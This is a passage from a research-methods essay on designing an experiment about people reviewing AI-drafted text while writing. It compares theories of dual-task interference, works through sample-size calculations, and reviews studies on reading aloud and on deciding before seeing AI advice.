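Participants should earn half of their bonus for the review and half for the other task, and both simultaneous conditions should use the same instructions. Participants shouldn't find out which answers were right until the end, because feedback could teach them how often the AI is wrong.

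Even with equal pay, some people will favour one task. In *Quantifying resource sharing in working memory*, Pougeon, Camos and colleagues (2024) scored each part of a two-part task as a proportion of the highest level the person could reach on it. To measure that level here, everyone would first do a short session of each task alone. Suppose two people each catch 7 errors out of 10 when they only review, and write 20 acceptable sentences when they only write. When they do both, one still catches 7 errors but writes 14 sentences, a loss of 30%. The other still writes 20 sentences but catches 5 errors, a loss of 29%. The two people show about the same interference but have different allocation policies.

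The experimenter should report both losses as well as their sum, since a 10% drop in sentences written may not be equivalent to a 10% drop in errors detected. The experimenter also needs the false-alarm rate on the 40 true claims to separate sensitivity from criterion.

### What each explanation expects

Researchers who favour different theories can agree on what would count against each one before they collect any data. Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018), in *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory*, did this kind of work together in four experiments, although they held three opposing theories. For the review experiment, their table of expectations might look like this:

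| Explanation | Review alone | While composing | While solving the puzzle | Alternating blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate resources | Baseline | Largest combined loss | Smaller loss | No loss if people carry nothing over |
| One general resource | Baseline | Loss | Same loss | Little loss |
| Bottleneck | Baseline | Slower, with misses only if time runs out | Same delay | No loss |
| Switching costs | Baseline | Loss if people switch back and forth | Same loss if the puzzle leaves as much to remember | Misses just after a switch |
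| Complacency | Some misses, especially after a run of true claims | More misses if composing seems more urgent | Same, if the puzzle seems as urgent | About the same as review alone |

If composing and the puzzle reduced review accuracy equally, that would count against separate resources, but it wouldn't show which other explanation is right, because several are compatible with that result. To test for complacency, the experimenter could start half of each group with 30 true claims and the other half with a set that contains obvious errors. If complacency is the cause, the people who began with the true claims should miss more errors afterwards, whereas a shortage of mental resources gives no reason to expect a difference.

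If a bottleneck is the cause, accuracy should recover when each claim is shown for longer. If the cause is a general resource that people also need for remembering, their ability to catch contradictions with earlier claims should fall more than their ability to catch other errors. To test whether switching between tasks lowers accuracy, the experimenter can place half of the planted errors just after a switch and use the same positions for the other groups.

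Besides serving as a baseline, the group that only reviews shows how many errors people miss even when they aren't writing. If its members catch 70% of the errors, writing can't explain why they miss the other 30%.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall in hits from 70% to 60%, using the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding the fall if it is real (80% power). The number of judgements of planted errors needed in each condition is

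n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but ten judgements by one person aren't, because a careful reviewer tends to catch many errors and a careless one few. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the experimenter has to multiply 353 by

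1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

This gives about 671 judgements, or 68 people per group and 272 in all.

The correlation of 0.1 is a reasonable guess. The statistical models in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, imply correlations of roughly 0.11 to 0.16, and Leijten and colleagues' model implies about 0.03. At 0.16, each group would need 87 people instead of 68. If the correlation is 0.1, planting 20 errors per person rather than 10 would reduce each group only from 68 people to 52, and the text would look less like the output of a good AI.

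Sixty-eight people per group is enough to detect a ten-point loss from writing, but not to test multiple resource theory properly. If people catch 60% of the errors while composing and 65% while solving puzzles, the study would need 279 people per group by the same calculation. Having the same people do both would reduce this to about 133 in total, because differences in general ability would cancel out. The study would need more people if some lost much more accuracy than others, and participants might review differently the second time because they had learned what the errors look like.

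### Arranging review around the writing

Most of the evidence for particular ways of arranging review is indirect, because it comes from proofreading, single sentences or tasks without text.

In theory, the safest arrangement is a **separate pass after drafting**, in which the doctor writes her reply first and then checks the AI draft without composing anything. The separate-resource, general-resource and bottleneck explanations all favour this if she has enough time. Having already seen the AI draft may even help her. *Proofreading familiar text* reports that people found errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages, although that line of research began with spelling errors, which are very different from a false recovery time.

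A separate pass takes extra time, and a busy doctor can easily skip it. By then she may also have copied an error from the draft into her reply, and she would have to compare the two again to catch it. Complacency would also remain a problem.

A writer who has to work on both texts together has a reason to finish her sentence before correcting an error, because switching between tasks hurts performance. The evidence mostly shows what people prefer, since the more accurate writers in Leijten and colleagues' study had chosen their own order. In *Coordinating the cognitive processes of writing*, students who had to correct the error first didn't always manage to, depending on how much they had to remember and the type of error. Finishing the sentence first may therefore be the easier habit to keep.

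Finishing the writing before correcting the error may not be the fastest order. Leijten and colleagues mention a follow-up experiment in which sentences took less time for writers who had to correct errors first. The doctor could also forget the error while she finishes writing, so it would help to mark it before she carries on.

Threaded cognition suggests using notes that hold her place, such as a mark beside the last claim she checked. The support for this comes from experiments on people alternating between small tasks, not from tests of such notes in AI review. The notes take only seconds to make, but if she ticks a paragraph after skimming it, she may later trust the tick and never go back.

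According to multiple resource theory, **hearing the AI text read aloud** should also help, because it leaves the eyes free for writing. There is good evidence for a similar method, but in it people read the text aloud themselves. Cushing and Bodner, in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, compared reading aloud with reading silently and with reading a deliberately difficult font. The texts in their second experiment contained one to five errors of grammar or word choice, of a kind that spelling and grammar software often misses (Nebel, 2022, *When Revising, Read Out Loud*). People found far more of these errors when reading aloud, but they didn't notice the benefit and afterwards rated silent reading just as highly.

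Reading aloud would probably help the doctor in a separate pass, but it would be a bad choice while she is composing, because speaking would occupy the inner speech she needs for her own sentence. Software can read to her instead. The UNC Writing Center's *Reading Aloud* notes that an automated reader won't cover up errors and can repeat a paragraph as often as the writer likes. This is practical advice rather than an experimental result. Hearing the text beforehand didn't help Leijten and colleagues' students correct more errors, and most people take longer to listen to a text than to read it.

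### Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's

The anchoring and complacency explanations suggest a different change, having people **decide before they see the AI's answer**. Multiple resource theory gives no particular reason to do this. Kokje and colleagues tested this change in three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

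In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and had to request it for the rest. They requested it for only 27% of those pairs. When they had to request the verdict, they were less accurate on pairs the AI had judged correctly than when they saw it automatically. They were somewhat more accurate on pairs it had got wrong, although that gain wasn't statistically significant. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. People who requested the verdict tended to follow it, probably because they requested it when they were unsure.

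Another 77 people always saw the verdict but sometimes had to ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for it about 13% of the time and agreed with the AI less when they did. This made them less accurate on pairs where the AI was right and not reliably more accurate where it was wrong.

In the last experiment, 86 people made their own decision first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed. Kokje and colleagues compared this with showing the verdict from the start:

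| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's error independently, so saw no verdict | Not applicable | 1.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |

People gave in to wrong advice less often when they decided before seeing the AI's verdict. But they sometimes made the same mistake as the AI on their own, and then nothing alerted them to it. Counting those cases, they shared the AI's errors in 2.8% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw the verdict from the start. Overall accuracy was about the same.

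Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also make people use less of the correct advice. In the last experiment, this drawback appears only when people's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, people who got delayed advice kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. Across all decisions, they rejected correct advice less often than people who saw it from the start, because they had usually reached the right answer already.

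When the AI is usually right, rejecting correct advice can do more harm than accepting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. People overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. With one interface, they rejected 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice. With another, they rejected 35% of the wrong advice and 23% of the correct advice. These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.31 for the first interface and 0.38 for the second, so the interfaces mainly changed how readily people objected. Similarly, an arrangement that makes a doctor more sceptical could lead her to correct more errors but also delete more good advice.

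People may also dislike having to think first. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which encouraging deliberation reduced over-reliance but earned worse ratings from users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests prompts that encourage deliberation in AI-assisted writing. Participants see AI plans with planted errors and judge whether the plan and draft are ready, both before and after the prompt. That design can show whether a prompt changes anyone's mind, but not whether the habit of deliberating lasts. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested such strategies within single sessions.

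To decide everything first, a doctor would have to write the whole reply before opening the AI draft, which would give up most of the time the draft could save. A quicker option is to write down the two or three facts that matter most, such as when the patient can swim and which symptoms need urgent care, and then look for them in the draft. The list should help her notice omissions as well as wrong numbers, and because it is on paper, she doesn't have to keep it in mind while she writes. It won't help with a fact she has wrong or didn't think to list.
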